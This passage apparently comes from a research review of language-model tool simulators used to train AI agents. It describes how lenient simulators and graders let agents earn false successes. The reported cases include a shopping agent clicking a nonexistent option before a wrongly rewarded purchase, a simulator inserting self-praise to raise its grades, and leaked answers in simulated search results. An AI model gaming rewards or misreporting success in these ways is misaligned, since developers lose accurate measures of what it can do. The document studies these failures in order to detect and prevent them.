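### Unknown rules and persuasive wording

A tool's description seldom lists everything that the tool checks. For example, an airline's booking tool may refuse changes within two hours of departure. A simulator given only the function's name and arguments doesn't have this rule, so it has to base its response on what booking systems usually do.

*EnvSimBench* shows that models sometimes replace a tool's rules with general knowledge even when they have the code. After a call to return borrowed equipment, four models gave the equipment the same new status, a plausible word that appears nowhere in the code. The imaginary latitude rule in the wildlife database is a similar case. This probably happens more often when the code is missing, but the benchmark does not test that.

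A more speculative weakness is that the wording of a tool call may sway a language-model simulator. Suppose the agent adds a note to its flight-change call, stating that the airline has already verified the booking code. A program would store or ignore the note, but a language model might accept it as true and confirm the change. If the agent happened to write such a note during training and was rewarded for the confirmed change, it would become more likely to write one again.

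The closest measurement is of simulated users rather than simulated tools. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for making simulated users more reliable, measured how many of an agent's reported successes came from conversations in which the simulated user broke its own instructions. The share was 48% to 61% with the ordinary simulators it tested and 34% with its own. Some users revealed key information too early, and others gave in unconditionally when the agent struggled. These are not all false successes, since the agent might have succeeded even if the user had followed its instructions. Giving in is also a natural error when a model plays a person, and it may be less common when the model simulates a database.

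The other parallel comes from the training of *Qwen-AgentWorld* itself. Another language model graded the simulator's replies, and the simulator learned to raise its grades by inserting praise for its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The grader's scores did therefore depend on mere wording, and reinforcement learning led the simulator to exploit this. The inserted phrases reported success, which also suggests one way a simulator could become too positive. The developers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed checks and requiring exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable.

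### Simulators that have never seen a failure

A simulator trained on recorded interactions can only learn about the failures that the records contain. *EnvSimBench* tested this by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the state, then evaluating it on the 100 calls that fail or change nothing. None of the model's replies were correct. Where the program returned an error or a plain acknowledgement, the model tended to write the kind of success message that follows a completed change. Adding failed and no-change calls to the training data raised its reply accuracy on the same 100 calls to 78%.

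The faulty version had the highest overall state accuracy in that comparison, at 47.5%, against 45.3% for the version with balanced data. It also correctly predicted no state change in 96% of the failed and no-change calls. A developer who chose a simulator by state accuracy alone would have picked the one that reports failed calls to the agent as successful.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a policy's results in a learned simulator can differ from its results in a conventional physics program. Singh rebuilt a published neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot, using 10,000 recorded steps in which the robot never fell. Walking policies trained in three of these rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in the physics program. A policy trained in the originally released simulator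 fell in only 10% of its physics episodes, even though its simulated return was lower than theirs.

The physics program was Singh's own, and no real robot was involved. Missing falls are only part of the explanation, because the data also covered few walking speeds and the policies moved into situations far outside it. Singh then trained new simulators on six million steps with much more varied motion, but these produced too many falls. The original authors' walking policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics program and in 15.5% of episodes in one of the new simulators. Policies trained in the new simulators still did not walk, which Singh attributes partly to two mistakes in the training set-up.

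Li and colleagues' results also suggest that broader training data can change the direction of a simulator's errors without removing them. They trained one simulator for the science game on the behaviour of GPT-4o alone and another on that of four agents, then tested both with four agents that neither had seen. The simulator trained on GPT-4o was too strict, reporting success in 26% of attempts when 33% succeeded on replay, while the other was too lenient, reporting 43% when 34% succeeded. One possible reason is that the four training agents succeed more often than GPT-4o (48% on average, against 35%), which would have put more successes into the training data.

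Ordinary data cleaning could have a similar effect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* skips stretches in which an agent receives garbage output, hits an error and tries again. For graphical interfaces, it also drops steps that left the screen unchanged. This is reasonable because many of those steps reflect a slow network and would teach the simulator to copy the previous screen. But it may also remove examples of buttons that do nothing, which a simulator needs to reproduce.

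### Giving the simulator the state and the code

*EnvSimBench* recommends giving the simulator the current state and the tool's code at every step, as its own tests do. The simulator then doesn't have to reconstruct the state from earlier steps, which probably explains much of the good performance on invalid calls. But simulators still update the state unreliably in this format, with scores of 10% to 23%. If the simulator's predicted state becomes the input to the next step, errors will accumulate again.

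A developer who has a tool's code and state can usually run the code and get the exact answer, so supplying the code to a language model makes most sense when the code cannot run, perhaps because it depends on an outside service. Supplying a detailed starting state is useful in more cases.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written summary of the state instead. After each call, a helper model updates the summary, for example by changing three apples in the cart to two, and the simulator uses it to write the next reply. Gecko is meant for rehearsing a task before using the real tools, so no agent trains against it.

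Zhang and colleagues tested the summary and the replies together. They took GPT-4o's attempts at a set of tasks, with an official program's verdict on each, and asked a language model to judge the same attempts. The judge accepted 96.7% of the successful attempts with replies from the real tools and 91.3% with simulated replies. It correctly rejected 87.5% of the failed attempts in both cases. On these attempts, the simulation added false failures but did not raise the rate of false successes. The test covered only GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour, and an agent trained against Gecko might behave quite differently.

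### Training a specialised simulator

In the *EnvSimBench* experiments, the small model, fine-tuned on a balanced set of 6,230 calls, got the state right in 45.3% of the 400 samples. The best of the seven large models scored 42.3%, or 43.5% with reasoning turned on, so the small model led by 7 to 12 samples. The small model's state accuracy works out to about 27% on calls that should change something, and was 2% on calls that should make five changes.

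The model's main advantage is cost. Its developers used it in place of several large models in a system that generates and filters training environments, and they report savings of over 90%. The number of environments that passed the filter rose from 191 to 204. The developers acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the filter's data resemble the model's training data.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies the same idea on a far larger scale. Its bigger model averages 58.7 out of 100 on its developers' benchmark, against 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The grading is less strict than *EnvSimBench*'s and accepts any plausible timestamp. During training, factual accuracy remained the weakest of the five qualities graded. The specialised training still made the simulator more useful. An agent trained in its simulations gained 4.3 and 7.1 points on two tests of everyday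 digital work. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the agent gained 1.3 points on one test and nothing on the other.

### Checking the arguments before replying

A simulator can also check a call before it replies, most simply by following an instruction in its prompt. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* prompts its small simulator to return an error if the tool does not exist or a required argument is missing. For valid calls, the prompt asks for realistic details, such as "ID: a7c3f91b-2e8d" instead of "ID: 123". A call with an invented booking code would pass both checks, and the simulator would then be under instructions to make the result look convincing.

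Gecko and *SynthTools* both use ordinary code to check that the tool exists and that the required arguments are present and have the right types. A language model then looks for errors of meaning. In Gecko's example, a stock-price tool expects a ticker symbol such as AAPL, but the agent enters "Apple Inc.", which is a valid string but not a ticker.

On a standard set of single tool calls, Gecko accepted every correct call and caught every formal error. It caught 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the helper model. Removing the checks lowered the accuracy of Gecko's agent by 1.5%, so the checks make a modest difference to an agent that is not trying to get past them.

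The invented booking code is well formed, so only the check on meaning could catch it. To be sure, the helper model would need the list of real reservations. Castellani and colleagues give their simulator such records, and their hand-checked sample included calls that contradicted the records. Gecko's helper model has the user's request and the tool's description, which may not be enough.

Neither set of figures includes calls that an agent learned to make by training against these checks. If the helper model consistently misses one kind of error, an agent in training can learn to make that kind, and the detection rate can fall well below 71%.

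## False successes that multiply during training

The theory predicts that an agent trained in a lenient simulator will get more and more false successes. Mao and colleagues tested this in a simulated online shop. They saved copies of the agent at several points in training, let each copy shop in the simulator, then replayed every recorded action in the program the simulator imitates. Between the 30th and 75th updates, the number of false successes more than tripled.

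### The shop and its simulator

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shopping program from 1.18 million Amazon products and collected 12,087 written requests for it. A request might ask for black-and-blue sneakers that can stand rain and cost less than $90. The agent types a search, opens a product from the results, clicks the options it wants, such as a size or a colour, and presses the buy button, which ends the rollout. The program then computes a score:

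*r* = *t* × (*a* + *o* + *p*) / (*A* + *O* + 1)

Here *A* is the number of attributes in the request (such as "waterproof") and *O* is the number of options. The purchase satisfies *a* of the attributes and *o* of the options, and *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor *t* lowers the score if the item is the wrong type, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. The agent never sees the program's list of each product's attributes, so it has to infer them from the product's description.

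Mao and colleagues use a version with 1,000 products and reward only a full score of 1. An agent that meets five of six requirements therefore earns nothing, like one that fails to buy anything within 15 actions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned the simulator on 70,000 shopping sessions by GPT-4o, including failed ones. After a purchase, the simulator writes the next page and the score, which becomes the agent's reward. It has no catalogue or hidden attributes beyond what it retained from fine-tuning, so it has to make up the search results and guess whether a purchase fits the request. In single-step tests, it got the next page and the reward exactly right 79% of the time. The agent and the simulator are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

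In this audit, "real execution" means running in the WebShop program, not in a live shop. The program checks product types by matching text, which can give wrong results, so a few of the false successes may be reasonable purchases that the program rejected.

### Replaying 9,216 rollouts

The audit covers nine saved copies of the agent. Three come from training in the simulator alone. The other six come from runs in which real execution supplied the rewards for a quarter of the groups, and these runs used different rules for choosing which groups to check. Each copy attempted the same 128 tasks, all held out from training, eight times each, for 1,024 rollouts per copy.

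If a recorded action was impossible in the shop program, such as clicking an option the page did not offer, the page stayed the same and the replay moved on to the next action.

| Source of rewards | Update | False successes per 1,024 | False failures per 1,024 | Tasks with a wrong result, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 30 | 37 | 8 | 29 |
| Simulator only | 60 | 118 | 11 | 53 |
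| Simulator only | 75 | 131 | 12 | 56 |
| A quarter checked, at random | 60 | 79 | 27 | 54 |
| A quarter checked, at random | 90 | 90 | 22 | 50 |
| A quarter checked, at random | 120 | 111 | 30 | 57 |
| A quarter checked, by expected effect on advantages | 60 | 62 | 19 | 43 |
| A quarter checked, by expected effect on advantages | 120 | 65 | 12 | 40 |
| A quarter checked, by predicted error | 120 | 79 | 25 | 52 |

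The simulator mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of each copy's rollouts, and 82% of the errors were false successes. When training used only the simulator, false successes rose from 37 to 131, mostly before update 60, while false failures stayed rare. The errors spread to more tasks, and the number per affected task rose from about 1.6 at update 30 to 2.6 at update 75.

The same simulator had inflated success rates much less for the seven agents that Li and colleagues tested without training them in it. Their simulated success rate exceeded the replayed one by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 3.9 points at most. For Mao and colleagues' agent, the excess was 2.8 points at update 30 and 11.6 points at update 75.

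A developer who audited the simulator only at update 30 would have found about 96% of its verdicts correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also shows that an early error rate can be a poor predictor of how training will go. In its experiments, a faulty checker accepted wrong numerical answers close to the right one. When the checker accepted such answers on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse. The paper concludes that the damage depends mainly on how often the agent shows the wrongly rewarded behaviour at the start of training and how well that behaviour agrees with the true reward.

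In the shop, correcting the wrong results changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 groups that had any. The median change was large, at 0.68 per attempt. In the simulator-only run, the average distortion over all 128 groups rose from 0.16 at update 30 to 0.34 at update 75. Correcting only the false successes would have removed 80% to 90% of this distortion.

Frequent wrong results do not always distort learning this much. Mao and colleagues also compared a program's verdicts with a language model's on 1,152 rollouts in a set of generated tool environments. The two disagreed on all but five rollouts, but in 139 of the 144 groups each gave every rollout the same reward, so the advantages were zero under both.

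Only 11 of the 512 rollouts mentioned earlier had a wrong reward, which fits poorly with the rise in false successes. These rollouts were the most recent complete groups in the archive of a simulator-only run covering updates 1 to 75, and seven of the 11 errors were false successes. Mao and colleagues warn against a direct comparison with the main audit, because these were training tasks and because 194 of the rollouts had no final score and counted as failures. But even among the 318 rollouts with a score, the seven false successes make up 2.2%, far below the 12.8% of all rollouts at update 75 in the main audit. Mao and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it may mean that the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

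### What the agent was buying

One task asks for gray, medium-size women's shorts with an elastic closure and faux fur, for less than $60. At update 75, the agent searched for these features, opened a pair of bike shorts, selected gray and medium, and bought them. The simulator confirmed the purchase and gave it a score of 1.0. The shop program also completed the purchase of the same shorts with the same options, but gave it a score of 0. Since the agent had selected the right color and size, the program probably rejected the shorts as the wrong type of product. All eight attempts at this task were false successes.

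A second case is closer to the invented booking code in the airline example. The task was to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood for less than $20. In several attempts, the agent found a suitable meat rub and bought it. In another, it opened the same rub, went back to the search page and ended up with a children's protein shake. The simulated page listed the shake at $100, in packs of 8 and 16 fluid ounces. The agent clicked "3.5 ounce" twice, although the page had no such option, and then bought the shake, which the simulator counted as a success.

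Clicking a missing option does nothing in the shop program, but in the simulator it adds the requested words to the transcript that the simulator uses to judge the purchase. This may be why the purchase passed, though one case cannot establish the cause. The false success gave the attempt an advantage of +0.24, so training would have encouraged it, whereas the correct result would have given it −1.64.

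The simulator also made the opposite mistake and marked correct purchases as failures. In one attempt, the agent was asked for a men's tuxedo-themed shirt in heather grey and size 3T. It opened the right shirt, selected every requested option and bought it, but the simulator gave it a score of 0.6, which counts as a failure. The simulator also failed three other correct purchases in the same group of eight attempts. When the task came up again later in training, it wrongly failed four more, so the error was probably not random. The paper gives no reason for the error, but 3T is a toddler's size, and a model that relies on general knowledge might well treat it as an error in a request for a men's shirt.

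Some mistakes are not caused by the simulator. An agent trained only in the simulator and an agent trained only in the shop program were both asked for a phone accessory with two options. Both found the right product but left the same option unset. A missing option is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, even when the simulator fails to detect it.

Mao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each behaviour occurred. The audit shows that false successes became more frequent, but not which behaviour became more common. Because the test tasks were new to the agent, the false successes are unlikely to come from memorising particular requests. The agent may still have learned quirks of particular products, since the training tasks used the same catalogue.

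### More purchases, or worse ones?

The number of false successes could rise for the harmless reason that the agent learns to complete more purchases. Only a purchase can count as a success, true or false, so more purchases will produce more false successes even if the simulator wrongly accepts the same share of them as before.

A better measure is the share of simulated successes that are false. Mao and colleagues do not report the number of simulated successes, but their other results allow a rough estimate. That number equals the successes on replay, plus the false successes, minus the false failures. On a separate set of 200 tasks in the shop program, the simulator-trained agent succeeded 29.5% of the time at update 30 and 48.5% at update 60. If replays in the audit succeeded at these rates, the figures per 1,024 rollouts would be as follows.

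| | Update 30 | Update 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on replay (estimate) | 302 | 497 |
| False successes | 37 | 118 |
| False failures | 8 | 11 |
| Simulated successes (estimate) | 331 | 604 |
| False share of simulated successes | 11% | 20% |

By this estimate, more frequent success explains only part of the rise. Simulated successes would have had to grow by a factor of 3.2 for the false share to stay constant, but real success grew by a factor of only 1.6. False failures grew by a factor of 1.4, roughly in line with real success, though the numbers are very small.

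The estimate combines two sets of tasks and two sampling settings. Replayed actions also tend to succeed less often than those of an agent that can see the real pages. In Li and colleagues' tests, replays in this shop succeeded about two-thirds as often. Lowering both replay figures by a third gives false shares of 16% and 27%, so the conclusion holds. Update 75 has no matching test score.

By the same estimate, about 30% of the agent's apparent improvement between the two updates was false, since simulated successes rose by 273 and false successes by 81. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured something similar directly, with a language model that grades answers instead of simulating tools. They trained a model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training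 steps, they took the criteria that were newly satisfied according to this grader and measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share, weighted by the importance of each criterion, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

This method separates new errors from those that already went undetected before training. Mao and colleagues could apply it to the shop by looking only at tasks that the agent began passing in the simulator after training.

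### Exploitation or near misses?

A rising false share could also come from near misses, because an agent's remaining failures may look more like successes as it improves. A beginner buys the wrong product, while a better agent buys the right product but forgets the size, which is harder for a simulator to detect. The simulator would then accept a growing share of failures even if the agent had learned nothing from the simulator's errors.

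*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports that one checker working without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The review adds that audits of fixed outputs may understate how many exploitable errors a policy produces in training, and that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. The shop audit comes close to measuring this because it holds the simulator and tasks fixed while the policy changes.

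The runs with partial checking help to separate near misses from exploitation. After 60 updates, the agent trained only on simulated rewards had 118 false successes, while the two agents that received real rewards for a quarter of their groups had 79 and 62. This difference suggests that the simulated rewards caused a substantial part of the problem. By update 120, the agent with 65 false successes had the highest real success rate on the development tasks of the three agents with checks, at 65.4%, compared with 62.0% for the agent with 111 false successes. If near misses were the main cause, the better agent should have had more false successes.

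The agents with checks also had more false failures at update 60 (27 and 19, compared with 11). This fits the theory that agents trained purely on simulated rewards come to rarely use methods that are wrongly marked as failures, since real rewards would help keep those methods in use.

Each of these comparisons uses a single training run per method. The audit also lacks the most useful control, an agent trained entirely in the shop program and then tested in the simulator. If such an agent produced nearly as many false successes at the same level of skill, near misses would be the better explanation. The evidence so far favours exploitation, though improved shopping and near misses probably account for some of the rise.

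### The opposite pattern in a household game

False failures can outnumber false successes. Mao and colleagues also replayed rollouts from ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. One saved agent attempted each of 320 games eight times in a simulator from Li and colleagues. The replay showed 45 false successes and 97 false failures.

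The ALFWorld simulator may be less lenient than the shop's because it starts with more information. Li and colleagues give it a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets that the agent cannot see, so it can check whether the mug is really in the cabinet. The shop's simulator has no catalogue to consult. Li and colleagues' own results are consistent with this explanation, since their seven agents succeeded slightly less often in the ALFWorld simulation (58.2%) than on replay (59.2%).

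The balance between false successes and false failures also depends on the agent's skill. As an agent improves, it produces fewer real failures that the simulator can misreport as successes and more real successes that it can misreport as failures, so the balance shifts towards false failures even if the simulator stays the same.

The ALFWorld figures come from one point in training (update 40), so they cannot show whether either error was becoming more frequent. False successes could have been increasing even while they were the rarer error. In the shop, however, false successes were more than four times as common as false failures by update 30, so the two environments differed fairly early in training.

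### Ten points for dancing

Gou and colleagues describe a false reward that changed an agent's next action. They used one language model, with different prompts, as both the player and the simulator of a text adventure called *Detective*. The player also had notes from earlier attempts.

The player was standing in a closet and tried something silly, entering the command "dance". The simulator replied "You can't dance here" and then reported that the score had gone up by ten points. The player concluded that amusing actions earn points, then entered "sing".

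The reply contradicts itself, and the player acted on the half that indicated a reward. This was not reinforcement learning, because the player chose to sing in response to a false score in its prompt, within a single rollout, and nothing had changed the model's weights. Reinforcement learning would make dancing more common in later games only if the invented points counted towards the training reward and the simulator awarded them often enough for attempts with dancing to score higher than the others.

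The error could still have reached the weights by imitation. Gou and colleagues train a copy of the model to reproduce the player's decisions without the notes, so a decision to sing can become a training example. On *Detective*, they measured how much of the notes' benefit the copy retained under different versions of this method. It retained 19% with long simulated games, 68% with a single simulated reply between two decisions, and 87% with no simulated replies.

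The version without simulated replies also did better on average across five games (84% against 57%), although it did worse in one of them. These results suggest that simulated replies often hurt performance, but not that invented rewards were the reason. In another excerpt, the simulator described the closet and then wrote the player's next command. Gou and colleagues present both excerpts as illustrations and do not estimate how common such errors are.

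### Can a policy predict its simulator's verdict?

An agent that exploits a simulator might be able to tell what the simulator will reward. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with agents that look for loopholes in regulations. In each environment, the agent reads a set of rules and a scoring scheme, such as those for airline tickets, and writes a plan in ordinary prose. The simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into a fixed list of actions, estimates their consequences and computes a score. The agent never sees the list of actions or the rules for their consequences.

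Training led the policy to plans that exploit loopholes. The researchers wanted to know whether these loopholes were in the regulations or the simulator had just overrated the plans. They collected 441 pairs of plans from 32 environments based on real regulations. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, but only one had earned points. The researchers then showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the scoring system would prefer.

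The model was right in 53.7% of 882 answers: 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it chose the first plan more often than the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot reliably predict what the simulator will do, and treat this as evidence that the policy's discoveries are not simply a product of the simulator's preferences.

The result counts against one form of exploitation, in which the policy knows which plans tend to succeed in the simulator, can report this when asked, and writes its plans accordingly. The model may still have a weak ability to recognize such plans, because it chose a plan about 7.5 percentage points more often when that plan was the successful one.

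The test does not rule out exploitation learned by trial and error, which requires no knowledge of the simulator's flaws. The shopping agent could have learned to click on a missing option without knowing that the simulator would accept the click. It is also unclear from the test's description whether "the policy LLM" means the model before or after training. If it means the model before training, the test cannot show what the model learned during training.

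A high score would also have been hard to interpret, because a policy that had learned the regulations perfectly would predict an accurate simulator's verdicts very well without exploiting any error. To detect exploitation, the researchers would need pairs in which the simulator is known to be wrong, but these imaginary institutions have no reference program that gives the right answer.

Two other checks by Liu and colleagues are more informative. A language-model judge matched about 91% of the strategies that training found in these environments to a loophole that regulators later closed or tried to close, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. This is good evidence that the policy was finding real loopholes, although a plan can describe a real loophole and still receive too high a score.

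Liu and colleagues also asked annotators whether the simulator had translated plans into actions reasonably. The annotators accepted 100% of the translations in which the simulator had recorded no action, but only 86% of those in which it had recorded at least one. The researchers sampled the plans from early, middle and late training but do not report the acceptance rate for each stage, which would show whether the policy was learning to write plans that the simulator misreads.

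## Simulators that know the answer, award the score or learn with the agent

After each purchase, the shop simulator generated both the page and the score, but it had to guess whether the purchase fitted the request. Other training systems put the correct answer in the simulator's prompt, use the simulator to judge the finished attempt, or have the agent simulate its own tools. Each of these designs can lead training to reward bad actions in a new way, though the resulting agents have often done well with real tools.

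### The correct answer in the simulator's prompt

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, train an agent to answer questions by searching the web, with a language model in place of the search engine. The agent writes a query, and the simulator returns five documents of about 30 words each. The agent can then search again or answer. Its reward measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one:

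*r* = 2 × *IN* / (*PN* + *RN*)

Here *PN* is the number of words in the agent's answer, *RN* is the number in the correct answer, and *IN* is the number they have in common.

The simulator's prompt contains the agent's query, the original question, the correct answer and the word "useful" or "noisy", which sets the quality of the documents it writes. Sun and colleagues include the question and answer to make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge. To teach it to write both kinds of document, they had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, then fine-tuned the simulator on the retrieved documents. They labelled documents useful if the attempt ended in a correct answer and noisy if it failed.

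Suppose the question asks where the director of *Jaws* was born. A careful agent searches for the film's director and then for Steven Spielberg's birthplace, while a careless agent searches only for "Jaws film". A real search engine would mostly return snippets about the plot and the cast. The simulator's prompt contains the answer, "Cincinnati", and an instruction to write useful documents, so it may well mention that the film's director, Spielberg, was born there. The careless agent then copies the city and earns the full reward.

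Everything in that document is true, but the query would not have found it in a real search. The careless attempt gets the same reward as the careful one and takes fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake. Over many groups of attempts, training could therefore favour vague queries.

During training, Sun and colleagues gradually make the search results worse. At update *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

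*p*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>s</sub> + (*p*<sub>e</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>) × (*b*<sup>i/m</sup> − 1) / (*b* − 1)

where *p*<sub>s</sub> and *p*<sub>e</sub> are the probabilities at the start and the end, and *b* is normally 4. Most of the noise comes late. Halfway through training, the probability has covered only a third of the distance from *p*<sub>s</sub> to *p*<sub>e</sub>. If it goes from 0 to 60%, for example, it stands at 20% at the halfway point.

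This curriculum probably makes leaked answers rarer, but the agent still doesn't need a good query to get one. The formula depends only on the update number, so a vague query is no more likely to get noisy documents than a precise one. The correct answer also stays in the prompt when the simulator has to write noisy documents.

### Search agents with a real search engine

Sun and colleagues compared their simulator-trained agents with agents from Search-R1, an earlier method that trains with a real search engine. Both used Google when tested on seven question sets. The simulator-trained agent had the higher average score for five of six starting models, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and was 0.2 points behind for the sixth. One of the five leads depends on a single odd result, a score of 66% on a question set where the comparable agents scored about 41%.

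The size of the simulator mattered too. One small Qwen model averaged 32.4%, 33.1% and 34.0% after training with fine-tuned simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. It averaged 32.5% after training with Google, and 28.7% to 31.1% with simulators that were prompted but not fine-tuned.

An agent that depended on leaked answers should do badly with Google, so these results are good evidence against a large effect. The number of searches is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In one run, it fell early in training, then rose with the reward and levelled off. If one vague query usually brought up the answer, the agent would have had little reason to search more. However, the growing noise may also have forced it to repeat searches.

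*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a second comparison, with more mixed results. With three of four Llama models, the agents trained with ZeroSearch beat those trained with Search-R1 by 0.3 to 4.4 points. With the fourth, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the ZeroSearch agent scored 27.9% and the Search-R1 agent 40.4%. Leakage is only one of many possible causes of that failure.

None of these comparisons measures leakage directly. Measuring it would require counting how often the simulated documents contain the answer when real search results for the same query do not, ideally at several points in training. A simpler experiment would remove the answer from the simulator's prompt and train again.

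### Simulators that see the user's request

A simulator can accept incorrect calls even if its prompt contains only the user's request. If the prompt states that the customer wants to fly on Thursday, the simulator may confirm any call that moves a booking to Thursday, even if the booking code is wrong.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia-RL, a system that uses simulators of this kind. OpenAI's o4-mini simulates the tools. For office tasks involving calendars, spreadsheets and email, its prompt contains the task, the associated test data, the permitted actions and the history. For airline and shop customer service, the prompt contains a reference conversation. When the agent makes a well-formed call, the simulator must reuse any related result from that conversation. If there is none, it is told to "generate reasonable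 results for the tool response based on the query parameters".

That instruction covers the invented booking code almost exactly. The code appears nowhere in the reference conversation, so the simulator has to make up a reasonable result for it. In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, the agent looks up a customer whose details are missing from the reference, and the simulator invents an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. Inventing these details is harmless if the customer exists, but the simulator could make up a nonexistent customer in the same way.

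*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulator much less information. If a call exactly matches one in a recorded conversation, software returns the recorded reply. Otherwise a language model receives the tool's input format, some example calls with their results, and the new arguments. It doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't fit its reply to the user's goal unless the arguments reveal that goal. Its instructions also forbid hints about how to fix a failed call. But it has no list of real bookings, so it may still accept an invented booking code.

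A lenient simulator would do more harm if the agent were rewarded for every accepted call. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to plan sequences of up to 20 tool calls. At each step, the agent earns 0.5 for choosing the same tool as a reference solution. It also earns 0.5 if the simulated call returns no error, and loses 0.5 if the call fails. The agent therefore earns 0.5 for an unrelated tool if the simulator accepts the call, and nothing for the right tool if the simulator rejects it.

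The agent has few ways to exploit this because the trained policy chooses only the tool. The arguments come from a stored set of frequently used, executable ones, and a separate record of past successes guides the choice among them. The policy therefore can't learn to invent a booking code, although it could learn to prefer tools that the simulator seldom rejects. On Toolathlon, a test with long tasks, GPT-4o judged that the resulting agent completed 20.3% of them, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method.

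### One model for the replies and the reward

In Simia-RL, o4-mini also reads the conversation after each attempt and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For office tasks, it is told to look for evidence in the history and warned not to accept the agent's own claim that it has finished. For customer service, it is told to give a 0 if the agent formats a tool call wrongly, and that fulfilling the request is not enough if the agent broke the rules.

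These instructions guard against an agent that claims success without achieving it. They are little help when the simulated tool makes the false claim, because the reward prompts contain neither the test data nor the reference conversation. The judge has no independent record to check a false confirmation against.

If the simulator wrongly confirms 10% of invalid calls, a judge that relies on the conversation would reward nearly all of that 10%. A judge that can look up the bookings, but misses one false confirmation in ten, would reward only 1% of the invalid calls.

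A different model as judge could correct mistakes that o4-mini makes in both roles, such as misunderstanding the airline's rules. But it would still read the same false confirmation, and would need access to the records to know it was false.

Despite this weakness, Simia-RL worked well on office tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on simulated conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that need one application. They tested the model in the real environment on harder tasks.

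| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages explain its advantage. When a calendar entry failed, the real environment returned a short, fixed message. The simulator's message gave the reason, an overlap with a lunch break, and the agent chose another time and earned the reward. The simulator's reply was unrealistic, but it helped the agent find a successful attempt to learn from. This agent did better in an environment without such hints, though another agent might come to rely on them.

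The gains in customer service were smaller. On the airline and retail parts of the τ²-Bench test, reinforcement learning raised the average from 40.1% to 42.8% for one model and from 49.3% to 51.0% for another. Li, Inan and colleagues don't report how often o4-mini's verdicts in training differed from those of the real environment, so false successes could have increased even as the agent improved.

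*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested a model from the Simia project and found that it did well only on tasks close to its training data. The model scored 51.0% on the airline part of τ²-Bench, against 28.0% for the standard Qwen3-8B. It scored lower than Qwen3-8B on the telecom part (15.1% against 20.8%) and on a broad test of function calling (19.8% against 44.0%). These lower scores may reflect ordinary forgetting after narrow training. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it.

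### A checklist written in advance

CM2 uses a different model to decide what counts as success. Before training, GPT-5 reads a recorded conversation and writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each of the user's turns. Each question has a pass condition, examples of failure and a weight, and the weights for a turn add up to 1. One question is whether the assistant suggested cheaper vans when the monthly payment exceeded the user's budget. The reward is the total weight of the questions the agent passes, averaged over the turns. If the agent fails an essential question, the attempt ends early.

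During training, however, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters applies the checklist instead of GPT-5. The same model simulates the tools, so CM2 separates the simulator from the criteria but not from the judge.

How well the checklist protects against this depends on what each question is about. A false confirmation can't satisfy a question about whether the agent passed a particular booking code, because the judge has to look at the call. But Zhang, Song and colleagues also allow questions about the tool's reply, such as whether the agent obtained some piece of information by calling a tool. A simulator can satisfy that kind of question by inventing the information.

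They also compared giving a separate reward for each step with giving one reward for the whole conversation. Rewards for each step made the agent learn faster at first, but training then collapsed. With a single reward, learning was slower but more stable. They attribute the difference to random errors in the simulated replies and the judging, which partly cancel out over a longer conversation. A consistent error in the agent's favour would not cancel out.

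After reinforcement learning, the agent's score rose from 18.6% to 26.8% on τ²-Bench, from 19.4% to 36.5% on a test of multi-turn function calling, and from 56.2 to 68.2 on ToolSandbox. On the last two, it also beat the model that had simulated its tools and judged its work, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to get high scores from that judge.

### An agent that writes its own search results

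In Fan and colleagues' method, called self-search, the agent acts as its own simulator. It writes a search query, then writes the search results from memory, and continues until it gives an answer. With one model, self-search cut training time by a factor of 5.5 compared with ZeroSearch.

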